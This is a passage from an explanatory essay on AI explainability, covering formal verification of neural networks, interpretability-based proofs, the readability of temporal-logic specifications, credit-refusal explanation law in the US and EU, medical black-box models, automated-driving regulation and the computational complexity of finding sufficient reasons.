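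Waymo's breakdown by type of crash gives some support to the worry about totals. Its cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. These figures count crashes regardless of fault, so the rear-end figure partly reflects how other people drive. It doesn't show whether Waymo's cars brake in ways that surprise the drivers behind them or whether those drivers were just tailgating. Someone who wants to know would need an explanation of the braking.

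A record like this can replace explanation for some purposes. A city official who only wants to know whether the cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do can rely on it without knowing how the cars work. The record is not enough for an official in a snowy city, or for anyone who wants to know what the next version of the software will do. Waymo itself uses a safety case, rather than these statistics, to decide beforehand whether a release is safe enough. A safety case is a structured argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

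### Proving a property of a network nobody understands

Testing cannot rule out a failure rate above zero, but a mathematical proof can rule out failure for every input in a range. Such proofs about computer systems are called formal verification. They do not require anyone to understand why a neural network works.

The classic example is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers built an experimental version from 45 small neural networks. Each network takes five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both, and recommends one of five actions. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that most of these networks never recommend "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead, within a set range of distances, and flying towards the unmanned aircraft.

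Their program, Reluplex, looks for a counterexample to the property. Each of a network's 300 hidden units computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs either that sum or zero. Once the program has fixed which units output zero, the rest is linear arithmetic, which a computer can check exactly. There are 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, far too many to try, so the program fixes a unit only when it needs to and discards whole groups of combinations at once. If it rules out every combination, no counterexample exists and the property holds.

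A proof like this can replace a general explanation only if someone can state the property in terms of the network's inputs. That was possible for ACAS Xu because its five inputs are physical quantities. A driving network may receive millions of pixel values, and nobody has a formula for "all images that contain a cyclist". Without one, nobody can state the claim that the car always brakes for cyclists in a form that a verifier can check. A proof based on an incomplete specification would not cover the images that the specification leaves out.

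*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) notes that most earlier work on verifying networks concerns a narrower property, local robustness. A network is locally robust at a given input if small changes to that input do not change the output. For example, one might prove that a network still recognises the stop sign in a particular photograph if each pixel becomes up to 1% brighter or darker. The proof covers infinitely many images, but they are all nearly identical to the original, so it does not show that the network would recognise a stop sign partly hidden by a branch.

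Size is another obstacle. Gross and colleagues write that existing proof strategies scale badly, and that proofs about large models will have to be much more compact. Their remedy is to use an explanation of the network in the proof.

### How partial understanding shortens a proof

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind large language models, to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. There are only 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so a computer can try them all. This counts as a proof of a model's accuracy without using any explanation of how the model works. On average, the models are right 99.92% of the time.

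The researchers then worked out how the models do it. A transformer has a component called attention, which sets how much weight each item in the input gets. In these models, the weight grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up in the size of the number. The model then copies the numbers that get weight, so it outputs the largest one. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

One proof of the model's accuracy uses only two facts from the explanation of its mechanism, that the calculation separates into a few paths and that order doesn't matter. Because of these facts, the computer only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other) instead of every input. If the model is right about every such sequence built from an input's numbers, it is also right about that input. Other proofs use the whole explanation and save even more computation.

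| Proof | Use of the explanation | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try every input | None | About 140 trillion | 99.9% | About 1 billion |
| Try sequences of up to three different numbers | Part | About 34 million | 95.3% | About 16,000 |
| Shorter proof with the best guarantee | All | About 2 million | 70.2% | About 8,000 |

The last column is a rare attempt to measure how incomplete an explanation is. It gives the number of values one would still have to look up to describe the model's behaviour fully, assuming the explanation's claims about the model's structure are correct. Without an explanation, one needs 64 output scores for each of the 16.8 million inputs, but the full explanation reduces this to about 8,000 values in total.

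Shorter proofs give weaker guarantees because the explanation is not quite true. It treats some parts of the model as if they did nothing, when they have small effects. A proof has to assume that these effects combine in the worst possible way, so it guarantees only 70% accuracy for a model that is right almost every time. Gross and colleagues compared proofs of similar length and found better guarantees for models that matched the explanation more closely. In this reference's terms, a more complete explanation shortens the proof, while the strength of the guarantee depends on how sound the explanation is.

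*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats the same technique as a way to grade explanations, and cites further uses of it by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025). A program takes the model's weights and a proposed explanation, and returns the accuracy it can guarantee for the model. A good explanation gives a guarantee close to the model's real accuracy with little computation. This approach is attractive because the score does not depend on whether anyone finds the explanation convincing.

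It is hard to know how far the idea will extend. The models have one layer and perform a toy task, and the researchers say that the proofs brought no qualitatively new insights. The worst-case assumptions also become more pessimistic as models grow. When the researchers simplified several parts of the model separately, the possible combined error became orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why small errors don't accumulate in a real network, and a driving network has many more layers in which they could. The experiment also measures accuracy on a task with an exact right answer, which safe urban driving doesn't have.

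### When a complete description explains nothing

It is tempting to think that an exact and complete description of a system, if someone could write one, would make further explanation unnecessary. The following invented rule for a shuttle bus shows the difficulty:

The distance to the nearest person is at least 2 metres throughout the first 10 seconds, and the bus is at the next stop at some point within the first 60 seconds.

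The sign ◇ means "at some moment". The formula's rule about distance expires after ten seconds, and from then on the bus may pass people at any distance. Many readers would miss this limit and take the formula to mean that the bus reaches its stop within a minute and keeps two metres away from people throughout.

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested how well people notice such things. They had observed that many papers call formal specifications interpretable. They found 25 that made this claim about temporal logic, and none had tested it on people other than the authors.

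Their experiment used a game of capture the flag on a small grid. The blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home without running into the stationary red team. Each participant saw the starting positions and a set of rules in signal temporal logic, the notation that the bus example imitates. Participants had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win the game for blue. They could answer yes, or they could answer no for one of two reasons, either that no plan could obey the rules or that some permitted plan would lose. Sixty-two people completed the study, and each judged 30 cases after practice with feedback.

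On average, participants answered about 45% of the cases correctly, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. That is better than the 33% expected from guessing at random among three answers, but worse than the roughly 50% they would have scored by always answering "yes", since half of the specifications were valid.

People made the more dangerous error more often. They did well on valid specifications, but more than half the time they misjudged those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that participants stopped looking once they found one winning plan. A safety engineer has to look for a permitted plan that ends badly.

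Unfamiliar symbols do not seem to be the main cause. The rules were presented as formulas in some cases, and as indented English text or a decision tree in others. People preferred the text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. Familiarity with formal methods correlated modestly with accuracy. The 13 participants who rated themselves as familiar with the subject were very confident, about equally so whether they were right or wrong.

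The study has clear limits, and Siu and colleagues decline to apply the numbers directly to real robots. The task was new to everyone, the training was brief and a wrong answer cost a participant less than a dollar. The specifications also stated which plans were permitted but not which one the blue team would choose, so they did not fully specify its behaviour. But they contained everything a participant needed to answer the question, and each was only 17 to 49 symbols long. Rules for a real car would be far longer, which seems unlikely to make them easier to check.

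Even with a complete description, readers still need an explanation aimed at their question. Siu and colleagues suggest showing example runs next to a specification, or asking people to choose the valid run from several. They also propose training modelled on professions that look for broken rules, such as auditing. They reanalysed data from an earlier study in which people judged whether one particular run satisfied a formula, and found higher accuracy than in their own study. The comparison is loose because those participants had more training and only two answers to choose from, but the result is consistent with the suggestion about examples. For the shuttle bus, seeing a run in which it passes half a metre from someone at the kerb at second 11 without breaking a rule would probably help readers more than rereading the formula.

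## What the application domain requires

An explanation must at least answer the reader's question, and the application domain can require more. Someone whose loan application fails may only want to know whether to try another bank. In the United States and the European Union, the law entitles them to more, so a lender has to plan for this before choosing a model.

The table below compares four domains. Its last column combines what the law requires with what the reader seems to need, so some entries go beyond the legal requirements.

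| Domain | Possible harm | Who asks | Local or global | Minimum content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | Unjustified refusal, discrimination | Applicant, auditor | Local for the applicant, cohort or global for the auditor | The factors that decided the case; for the auditor, how each factor affects different groups |
| Medicine | Missed diagnosis, harmful treatment | Clinician, patient, hospital | Local at the bedside, global before the hospital buys the system | How certain the output is, and on which patients the developers tested the system |
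| Content recommendation | Wasted time, wide spread of harmful material | User, regulator | Mostly global | The main criteria, their relative importance and how to change them |
| Driving | Injury or death, including of people who never chose to use the car | Passenger, investigator, regulator, insurer | Local after a crash, global before approval | What the car detected, predicted and did, and which limits applied; before approval, the conditions it can handle and the evidence for this |

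The legal duty to explain does not grow with the stakes. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms must describe the main criteria they use to recommend content and why some criteria count for more than others. Regulators can also order the largest platforms to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of their recommendation algorithms. Self-driving cars can kill people, yet the rules for them mostly require evidence of safety. A plausible reason is that everyone recognises a crash as a failure, whereas people disagree about what a good news feed looks like. The recommender's specification is therefore less complete, which leaves more for an explanation to cover.

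### The principal reasons for refusing credit

American lenders who refuse credit have to give reasons under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is in charge of the regulation, and its *§ 1002.9 Notifications* says that the statement of reasons "must be specific and indicate the principal reason(s) for the adverse action". Lenders can't simply say that an applicant failed to reach the qualifying score or meet their internal standards. They can either send the reasons with the refusal or tell the applicant how to request them.

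The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons a lender gives to accurately describe factors it actually considered or scored. The lender may not leave out any principal reason. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender must say so, even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan.

The commentary requires much less completeness. A lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the residence was too short. The commentary also sets no fixed number of reasons, though the CFPB thinks that more than four are unlikely to help.

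The commentary describes two acceptable methods for identifying the principal reasons when a lender uses a scoring system. In both, the lender subtracts the applicant's points for each factor from the average points of a comparison group, and the factors with the largest shortfalls are the principal reasons. One method uses the applicants who just passed as the comparison group, and the other uses all applicants.

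This choice can change the answer. In the following invented example, an applicant has 65 points and needs 93.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 30 | 34 | 4 | 50 | 20 |
| Existing debts | 10 | 25 | 15 | 28 | 18 |
| Length of residence | 5 | 15 | 10 | 16 | 11 |
| Income | 20 | 21 | 1 | 26 | 6 |
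| Total | 65 | 95 | 30 | 120 | 55 |

If the lender gives two reasons, the first method produces existing debts and length of residence, while the second produces payment history and existing debts. Both answers are sound, and the commentary accepts both methods. The first answer is probably more useful to an applicant who wants to be approved next time, because it identifies how they differ from people who were barely approved. The applicant cannot tell which method the lender used.

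The example also depends on each factor having its own points. Many machine learning models don't assign points to individual factors, so the lender first has to estimate how much each factor contributed, and that estimate can be wrong.

Two CFPB circulars dealt with this problem. In Circular 2022-03, the agency said that a lender may not use a model so complex that the lender cannot give specific and accurate reasons. In Circular 2023-03, it told lenders not to rely on the checklist of reasons in its sample forms if the listed reasons did not match the real ones. The agency withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents. In *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), it said that guidance is generally not binding and that it now wanted to issue guidance only where this reduced the burden on companies. It left open whether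 it might reinstate some of the documents.

Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, writes that the CFPB issued Circular 2026-03, on complex algorithms, on 5 May 2026. This needs confirmation, because a trade column is weak evidence for a change in federal policy, and the number and content Liput gives closely resemble those of the withdrawn Circular 2022-03.

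The duty to give reasons does not depend on any of these circulars, because it is in Regulation B itself. The CFPB amended the regulation with effect from 21 July 2026, but none of the three amendments that the law firm Cooley lists in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* changes the statement of reasons. One of them eliminates the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a neutral-looking practice that harmed a protected group. To detect such harm, an auditor needs a cohort explanation of how the model treats that group, and lenders now have less reason under Regulation B to prepare one.

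### The logic behind a credit score

European law puts more weight on the applicant's ability to contest the decision. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what this phrase requires.

A mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer, identified as CK in the judgment, a €10-a-month contract. The company relied on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment firm, which rated her as insufficiently creditworthy. The firm told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. According to the Viennese court handling the dispute, the information the firm sent her even suggested that she was creditworthy.

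The Viennese court asked an expert what the firm should disclose. The expert wanted CK to receive the data about her, the mathematical formula, her value for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the firm to provide a list of scores that the same formula had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the firm's answer.

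The Court of Justice held that CK has a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough. She must be able to understand which of her data the firm used. The firm must explain the calculation even if it is complex.

The Court suggested that, for a credit profile, it could be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have changed the result. Suppose the applicant in the scoring example would have received 40 points for existing debts if she had none. Her total would have been 95, above the pass mark of 93. "We would have approved you if you had had no other debts" tells her how much would have had to change, unlike an American notice that lists only "existing debts". But it leaves out the points she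 lost for her length of residence. A lender could therefore follow the Court's suggestion and still omit a factor that the American rule would require it to name.

The word "actually" makes soundness a legal requirement here too. If the firm described an equally weighted profile but the real profile was different, the firm has to explain the difference.

A short explanation is hard for its reader to verify, and companies often claim that the details are trade secrets. The Court requires a company that makes this claim to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The Court also held that EU law does not allow an Austrian rule that generally denied access when it would reveal a trade secret.

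The right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also applies when a person makes the decision with the help of an AI system. It covers significant decisions based on listed "high-risk" systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. Anyone who believes that such a decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Knowing the system's role matters when a loan officer makes the final decision, since the applicant may otherwise contest a score that the officer ignored. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already grant the same right.

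Article 13 covers information for a different reader, the organisation that uses the system. A high-risk system must be transparent enough for that organisation to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Its instructions must include the intended purpose, the level of accuracy, known circumstances that could create risks and, where applicable, the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. A bank could have all this information without knowing why the model rejected a particular applicant.

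The EU has postponed much of this. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the duties for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The delay clearly affects Article 13. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but it depends on the classification of systems as high-risk, so it may be of little use before those dates. For now, the GDPR is the firmer basis for a European seeking an explanation of an automated rejection.

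### Medicine and the case for proven reliability

Medicine has high stakes, yet doctors have long used treatments they could not explain. The philosopher Alex London builds an argument on this history in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for decades, though its mechanism is still uncertain. Trials and experience justified these treatments by showing that they helped patients. But plausible theories about the body have often led doctors to use treatments that did not work.

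London concludes that medicine should judge a diagnostic system in the same way. Suppose an opaque system misses 5 tumours in 100 and an explainable one misses 8. A hospital that insists on the explainable system will miss three more tumours in every 100, and its patients may reasonably ask what they get in return. London would still restrict each opaque system to the specific tasks for which it has been shown to be accurate and reliable.

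A system that is reliable where its developers tested it may be unreliable elsewhere. Rich Caruana and colleagues describe an example in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). Researchers had trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One model, a readable set of rules, included the rule that asthma lowers the risk. Patients with asthma did die less often in the data, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care and the extra care saved many of them. Sending them home as low-risk would have been dangerous. A neural network was more accurate than the rules, but the researchers decided against using it on patients because it might have learned the same pattern and others like it that nobody had noticed.

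London has a good answer to this. The models could predict deaths under existing care, but nobody had shown that they could safely decide who should go home. Under his restriction, the hospital should not have used them for that decision without a further test.

A second case is harder for him. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (Zech et al., 2018) describes a neural network trained on X-rays from two hospital systems. The network ranked an image with pneumonia above one without about 93% of the time on new images from the same two systems, but only about 82% of the time on images from a third, although the task was the same. It could identify almost perfectly which hospital system an image came from. This was a useful clue to the diagnosis, because pneumonia was far more common in the images from one of the two.

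Testing revealed the drop in accuracy, as London would expect, but tests at the first two sources had not shown it. A hospital cannot repeat every test for every new scanner and group of patients. If it knows that the network uses the image's origin, it can tell which changes to worry about. London's argument therefore seems strongest where conditions are stable and people learn the true outcomes soon enough to notice a decline. An explanation is more valuable when someone wants to use the system in a new place, because it helps them judge whether the earlier evidence still applies.

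### What the rules for automated driving require

Carmakers mostly work under a version of London's standard. The AI Act hardly changes this, because it leaves cars to the existing system of type approval, in which an authority checks a vehicle's design before the maker may sell it. Article 13 therefore does not apply directly to type-approved vehicles. The European Commission only has to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new type-approval rules for AI used as a safety component.

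UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's constant attention. The manufacturer must give the approval authority documents that explain the system's functions, control strategies and safety concept. The car must also record certain events, including when the system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over or begins an emergency manoeuvre. This record helps an investigator establish whether the person or the system was driving, but it does not explain why the system steered as it did.

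The EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 requires manufacturers of fully automated vehicles to describe the operational design domain, show how the system deals with hazards, and report safety problems that occur on the road.

Documents like these could contain a good explanation of the model, but the rules do not clearly require one. The Tempe crash shows why the level of detail matters. If Uber had described its control strategy by listing every goal the system could assign to a pedestrian, a careful examiner could have spotted the gap. Saying that the system "predicts the paths of pedestrians" would also have described the strategy, but it would not have revealed the gap.

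The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Every authorised vehicle must have a company responsible for how it drives. Regulators can demand information from that company, and inspectors can investigate incidents to prevent further harm rather than assign blame. The Act makes it an offence to give false safety information or to withhold safety information. This matters because a report can mislead by omission, as Cruise's report on a 2023 crash did. These provisions do not create a general duty to explain the model, although an inspector might well need an explanation to find out what went wrong.

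Omeiza, Webb and colleagues (2021) knew of no explainability standard for automated driving when they surveyed the field in *Explanations in Autonomous Driving*. They suggest that the GDPR should apply because cars can collect sensitive data, such as a passenger's usual routes. This is a good reason to protect the data, but the GDPR's right to an explanation probably won't help a passenger who wants to know why the car braked, since it concerns decisions that use a person's own data and significantly affect that person.

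### Who is asking, and what for

Omeiza and colleagues illustrate the need for explanations with the "Molly problem", from the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. An empty self-driving car hits a girl called Molly as she crosses the road alone. Nobody sees it happen, so investigators have only the car's own information. An explanation should therefore include what the car observed and which road rules and traffic signs it acted on.

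An explanation written for Molly's investigators would be little use to a passenger in an ordinary traffic jam. The survey sorts readers into three classes, and the table adds some typical questions for them.

| Class | Readers | Typical question |
|---|---|---|
| A: end users | Passengers, people who may have to take over the driving, pedestrians, cyclists and other road users | Why did it stop, and is it safe for me to cross? |
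| B: technical groups | Developers, repair and maintenance technicians | Which part failed, and will it fail again? |
| C: regulators and insurers | Regulators, system auditors, accident investigators, insurers | Did the car follow the rules, and who is responsible? |

Omeiza and colleagues expect lay readers to be satisfied with an explanation that needs little background knowledge, and engineers to want fine detail in technical terms. Research at the time served some readers better than others. Of 20 selected works in the survey, only two explained a system's behaviour as a whole, and both were mainly about the plans of robots in general, so they could have offered little help to an auditor who had to approve a car.

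The classes are a helpful start, but readers in the same class can need very different things, depending on their purpose. An insurer settling a claim needs a local explanation of one crash. The same insurer, with the same expertise, needs to know how the cars behave in general when it sets the premium for a fleet.

In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) investigated how much purpose matters. Doshi-Velez co-wrote the paper, which is partly a follow-up to the 2017 list of factors. They first surveyed 35 experts on explainable AI, each of whom considered one of five applications: personal investment, loans, hiring, medical diagnosis and predicting whether offenders will reoffend. The experts rated how important 12 qualities of an explanation were for each of several purposes, on a scale from 1 to 5.

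In a second survey, the researchers asked similar questions of crowd workers with some investing experience. This survey covered only the investment application and left out the purpose of improving the model, which most of the workers knew nothing about. The workers first practised telling the 12 qualities apart, using explanations of film recommendations. The researchers excluded five people who finished suspiciously fast, leaving 32.

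In this study, an explanation was complete if it covered everything the AI uses to make its recommendations, or if it helped people understand many of those recommendations. The importance of completeness varied a good deal with the purpose.

| Purpose | Experts | Crowd workers | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision support: using the AI's advice on a case | 3.11 | 3.59 | 3.34 |
| Domain learning: using the AI to learn about the subject | 4.00 | 4.09 | 4.03 |
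| Auditing: checking that the AI meets legal or ethical standards | 4.37 | 4.19 | 4.28 |

The experts ranked completeness last of 12 qualities for decision support but third for auditing. One expert commented that completeness matters more for understanding the whole system, and that a person using a single prediction mainly needs to know how certain it is. Soundness was the most important quality overall. Participants also gave high ratings to explanations that state their limitations.

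These figures reflect opinions about imagined tasks. Liao and colleagues warn that the samples are small and that people's real behaviour may differ from their ratings. For example, an auditor may ask for a complete explanation and then overlook the important part of it. Still, the pattern makes sense, and experts and crowd workers largely agreed on how the priorities change with the purpose.

The application made no significant difference among the experts, but this doesn't show that domains are irrelevant. With 35 experts and five applications, each application had only about seven people, so the survey could easily have missed a real effect. All five applications were also high-stakes systems that advise a human decision-maker. The survey didn't cover video recommenders, or self-driving cars that have to act before anyone can read an explanation.

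The result fits Doshi-Velez and Kim's suggestion that tasks from unrelated fields can have similar needs. An auditor of a loan model and an auditor of a driving system both have to find out whether the system treats some group of people, such as applicants from one district or pedestrians in wheelchairs, worse than others. Each may learn more from the other's methods than from the explanations companies in their own industry write for customers.

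## What the model's structure makes possible

A model's structure limits which explanations people can get from it, so the law or a reader's purpose may call for one that nobody can produce for the model in use. The structure also determines how much needs explaining. An engineer can read the mechanism of a three-line rule list directly and only has to judge whether the rules are good. With a neural network, the engineer first needs an account of the mechanism, and that account may be wrong.

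### Models that serve as their own explanation

A short rule list or a small decision tree is its own explanation, because the text a person reads is the program the computer runs. An invented example is a tree that makes a car brake if there is an obstacle within 30 metres, the light is red or the speed is over 50 km/h. Even then, reading out the tree's tests in order isn't always the best explanation.

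Suppose the car is doing 60 km/h on an empty road with a green light. Its path through the tree is "no obstacle within 30 metres, no red light, faster than 50 km/h". The first two conditions are unnecessary, since at this speed the car would brake whether or not there was an obstacle or a red light. The speed alone is a sufficient reason, a set of input values that fixes the output whatever the other values are. In symbols, a set *S* of inputs is a sufficient reason for the output *f*(*x*) if *f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every *x*′ that has the same values as *x* on *S*.

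| Situation | Output | Path through the tree | Smallest sufficient reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle at 20 m, green light, 30 km/h | Brake | Obstacle | Obstacle |
| No obstacle, green light, 60 km/h | Brake | No obstacle, no red light, over 50 km/h | Over 50 km/h |
| Obstacle at 20 m, red light, 60 km/h | Brake | Obstacle | Any one of the three |
| No obstacle, green light, 30 km/h | Keep speed | No obstacle, no red light, not over 50 km/h | All three |

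In the third situation, there were two reasons for the car to brake besides the obstacle, but neither appears on the path through the tree. A passenger who hears only about the obstacle may therefore assume that the car would otherwise have kept its speed.

Decision tree paths often include conditions that the output does not need. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020), in *On Explaining Decision Trees*, prove that a path can be arbitrarily longer than a sufficient reason from which nothing can be removed. They also trained trees on many public data sets and, in most cases, found paths with unneeded conditions. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (2022) reports that even optimal sparse trees have such paths.

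A computer can easily remove the useless conditions. It starts with all the input values, drops one, and follows every branch of the tree that is still possible. If all those branches lead to the same output, the value stays out. Otherwise the computer puts it back. It then tests each remaining value in the same way. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) confirms that this kind of search takes polynomial time for trees, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the tree's size.

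However, a reason with no removable part is not always the shortest one. For example, a car might brake if it is going too fast, or if the road is both wet and dark. When all three conditions hold, "wet and dark" is a sufficient reason for braking and neither condition can be removed from it, but "too fast" is also sufficient and is shorter.

For large trees, even the shortest reason may be too long to read. One remedy, used in *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022), is to give up a little soundness by finding sets of values that fix the output in nearly all cases instead of all of them. On a spam data set, accepting any precision above 95% cut the average reason from ten features to five. Readers should be told about the exceptions, since their own case might be similar to one of them.

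### How hard the reasons are to find

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, use the difficulty of such searches to compare types of model. People often claim that trees and linear models are more interpretable than neural networks, and the researchers wanted to know whether this belief has a mathematical counterpart. They chose three types of model, each with yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output:

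- Free binary decision diagrams resemble trees, except that branches may rejoin. No path tests the same input twice. Every decision tree that avoids repeated tests is one of these.
- Perceptrons are linear classifiers. They add up a weight for each input that is present and compare the total with a threshold.
- Multilayer perceptrons are neural networks with one or more hidden layers.

| Question about one output | Decision diagrams | Linear classifiers | Neural networks |
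|---|---|---|---|
| Would changing at most *k* inputs reverse it? | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Is this set of values a sufficient reason? | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most *k* values? | NP-complete | Polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many inputs with these values get a "yes"? | Polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any entry with "complete" in its name, and most computer scientists believe none exists. One can quickly check a proposed answer to an NP-complete problem, or a counterexample for a coNP-complete one. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably harder, because they would stay hard even with a machine that solved NP problems instantly. #P-complete problems are counting problems.

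Linear classifiers make short reasons easy to find because their inputs do not interact. Suppose a system gives 4 points for a near obstacle, 2 for a wet road and 1 for darkness, and brakes at 5 points. On a wet night with an obstacle ahead, the total is 7. The obstacle adds the most points, but 4 is too few. Adding the wet road guarantees 6, so these two values are enough whether or not it is dark. A computer can find a shortest reason by ranking the values by points and adding them from the top until they reach 5. In an ordinary decision tree, the importance of one test can depend on the results of others, so no such ranking exists, and finding a shortest reason is NP-complete.

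It is hard even to check a proposed reason for a neural network's output. If the reason leaves 20 yes-or-no inputs open, there are more than a million ways to fill them in, and the reason is wrong if any one of them changes the output. Finding the shortest reason means searching through many candidates that are each hard to check.

These results matter legally because the Court of Justice suggested telling people how far a change in their data would have changed their credit score, which is close to the question in the table's first row. A lender with a linear scorecard can answer that question quickly and exactly, but one with a neural network may have to accept an approximate answer, and the "smallest change" it reports may not be the smallest.

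Depth also affects how hard a network is to explain. For the smallest-change question, Barceló and colleagues show that networks with 6 layers are easier to explain than networks with 36, provided that the weights have limited precision and a standard type of unproven assumption in complexity theory holds.

The table describes worst cases, so a particular network may be much easier than its entry suggests. The ranking also depends on the question. Finding the shortest reason is easier for linear classifiers than for decision diagrams, but counting is harder. A computer can approximate the count efficiently for a linear classifier, but probably not for a network. Computing time is also a poor measure of whether a person will understand the result. A computer can quickly find the shortest reason for a linear model with 10,000 inputs, but that reason may contain 4,000 of them. Barceló and colleagues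 acknowledge that most definitions of interpretability involve people, and do not claim that theirs is the right one.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Because a model's structure affects how well it can be explained, one could choose a readable model from the start. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to understand or if its owner keeps it secret.

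Her first argument is that a simpler model built to explain a black box must disagree with it somewhere, because if the two always agreed, one could discard the black box and use the simpler model. If they agree in 90% of cases, a defendant or a patient cannot tell whether their case is among the other 10%.

Her second argument is that people usually gain little by accepting a black box. When the inputs are meaningful quantities, such as age or income, she finds that simple and complicated methods often perform about equally well. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts have used to estimate the risk of reoffending. On data from Florida, a rule list with three rules predicted new arrests about as accurately:

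1. If the person is 18 to 20 years old and male, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.

The model predicts no arrest for everyone else. Anyone can see that the first rule treats young men differently from young women, and can argue about whether a court should allow that. Rudin proposes that nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs as well. Her weaker alternative would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

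The second argument seems stronger than the first. An explanation can be true without being complete enough to replace the model. For example, a verified sufficient reason for a neural network's output is true, but nobody could use it in place of the network. However, such reasons are hard to find and verify for neural networks, as Barceló and colleagues show, so people often settle for the unreliable substitutes that Rudin criticises.

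Her case is weakest for images. A single pixel value means nothing to a person, so a rule list about individual pixels would be unreadable as well as inaccurate. To address this, Rudin, Chaofan Chen and colleagues developed a network that identifies a bird by comparing parts of the picture with parts of training pictures. It can show, for example, that the bird's head looks like a clay-coloured sparrow's head in a training picture. It was nearly as accurate as comparable ordinary networks. However, another network calculates the resemblance, and Hoffmann and colleagues (2021) found that barely noticeable image compression could change which parts it treated as similar.

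For a self-driving car, Rudin's advice applies much better to the rules for choosing a speed than to the network that finds cyclists in camera images. Only some cars are designed with separate parts for these two jobs.

### One braking decision in three kinds of car

Suppose a car has just braked for a cyclist. An investigator wants a sound explanation, and the car's architecture determines what it can contain.

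| Design | Content of a sound explanation | What stays opaque |
|---|---|---|
| Modular | The objects the car detected, the paths it predicted for them, and the rule or cost that made the planner brake | How the perception network got from the image to the label "cyclist" |
| End-to-end | The changes to the recorded scene that make the braking disappear | Nearly everything between the sensor data and the plan |
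| Vision-language-action | The reason the system wrote, with test results showing how far the plan depends on it | What the part that plans the path takes directly from the images |

Modular systems have separate parts for perception, prediction and planning, and engineers decide what each part passes to the next. This is why the NTSB could reconstruct the Tempe crash second by second. The labels and predicted paths in its record were the actual inputs to the planner, so an explanation that quotes them is guaranteed to be accurate about what the planner used. It does not explain the perception step, because perception usually relies on a neural network.

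NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes an industry shift towards end-to-end driving systems, in which jointly trained networks map raw sensor data directly to the vehicle's motion. Engineers no longer have to design the connections between parts, and can train the whole system for good driving. But nobody has specified what the numbers inside the networks represent, so these systems don't produce log entries such as "cyclist".

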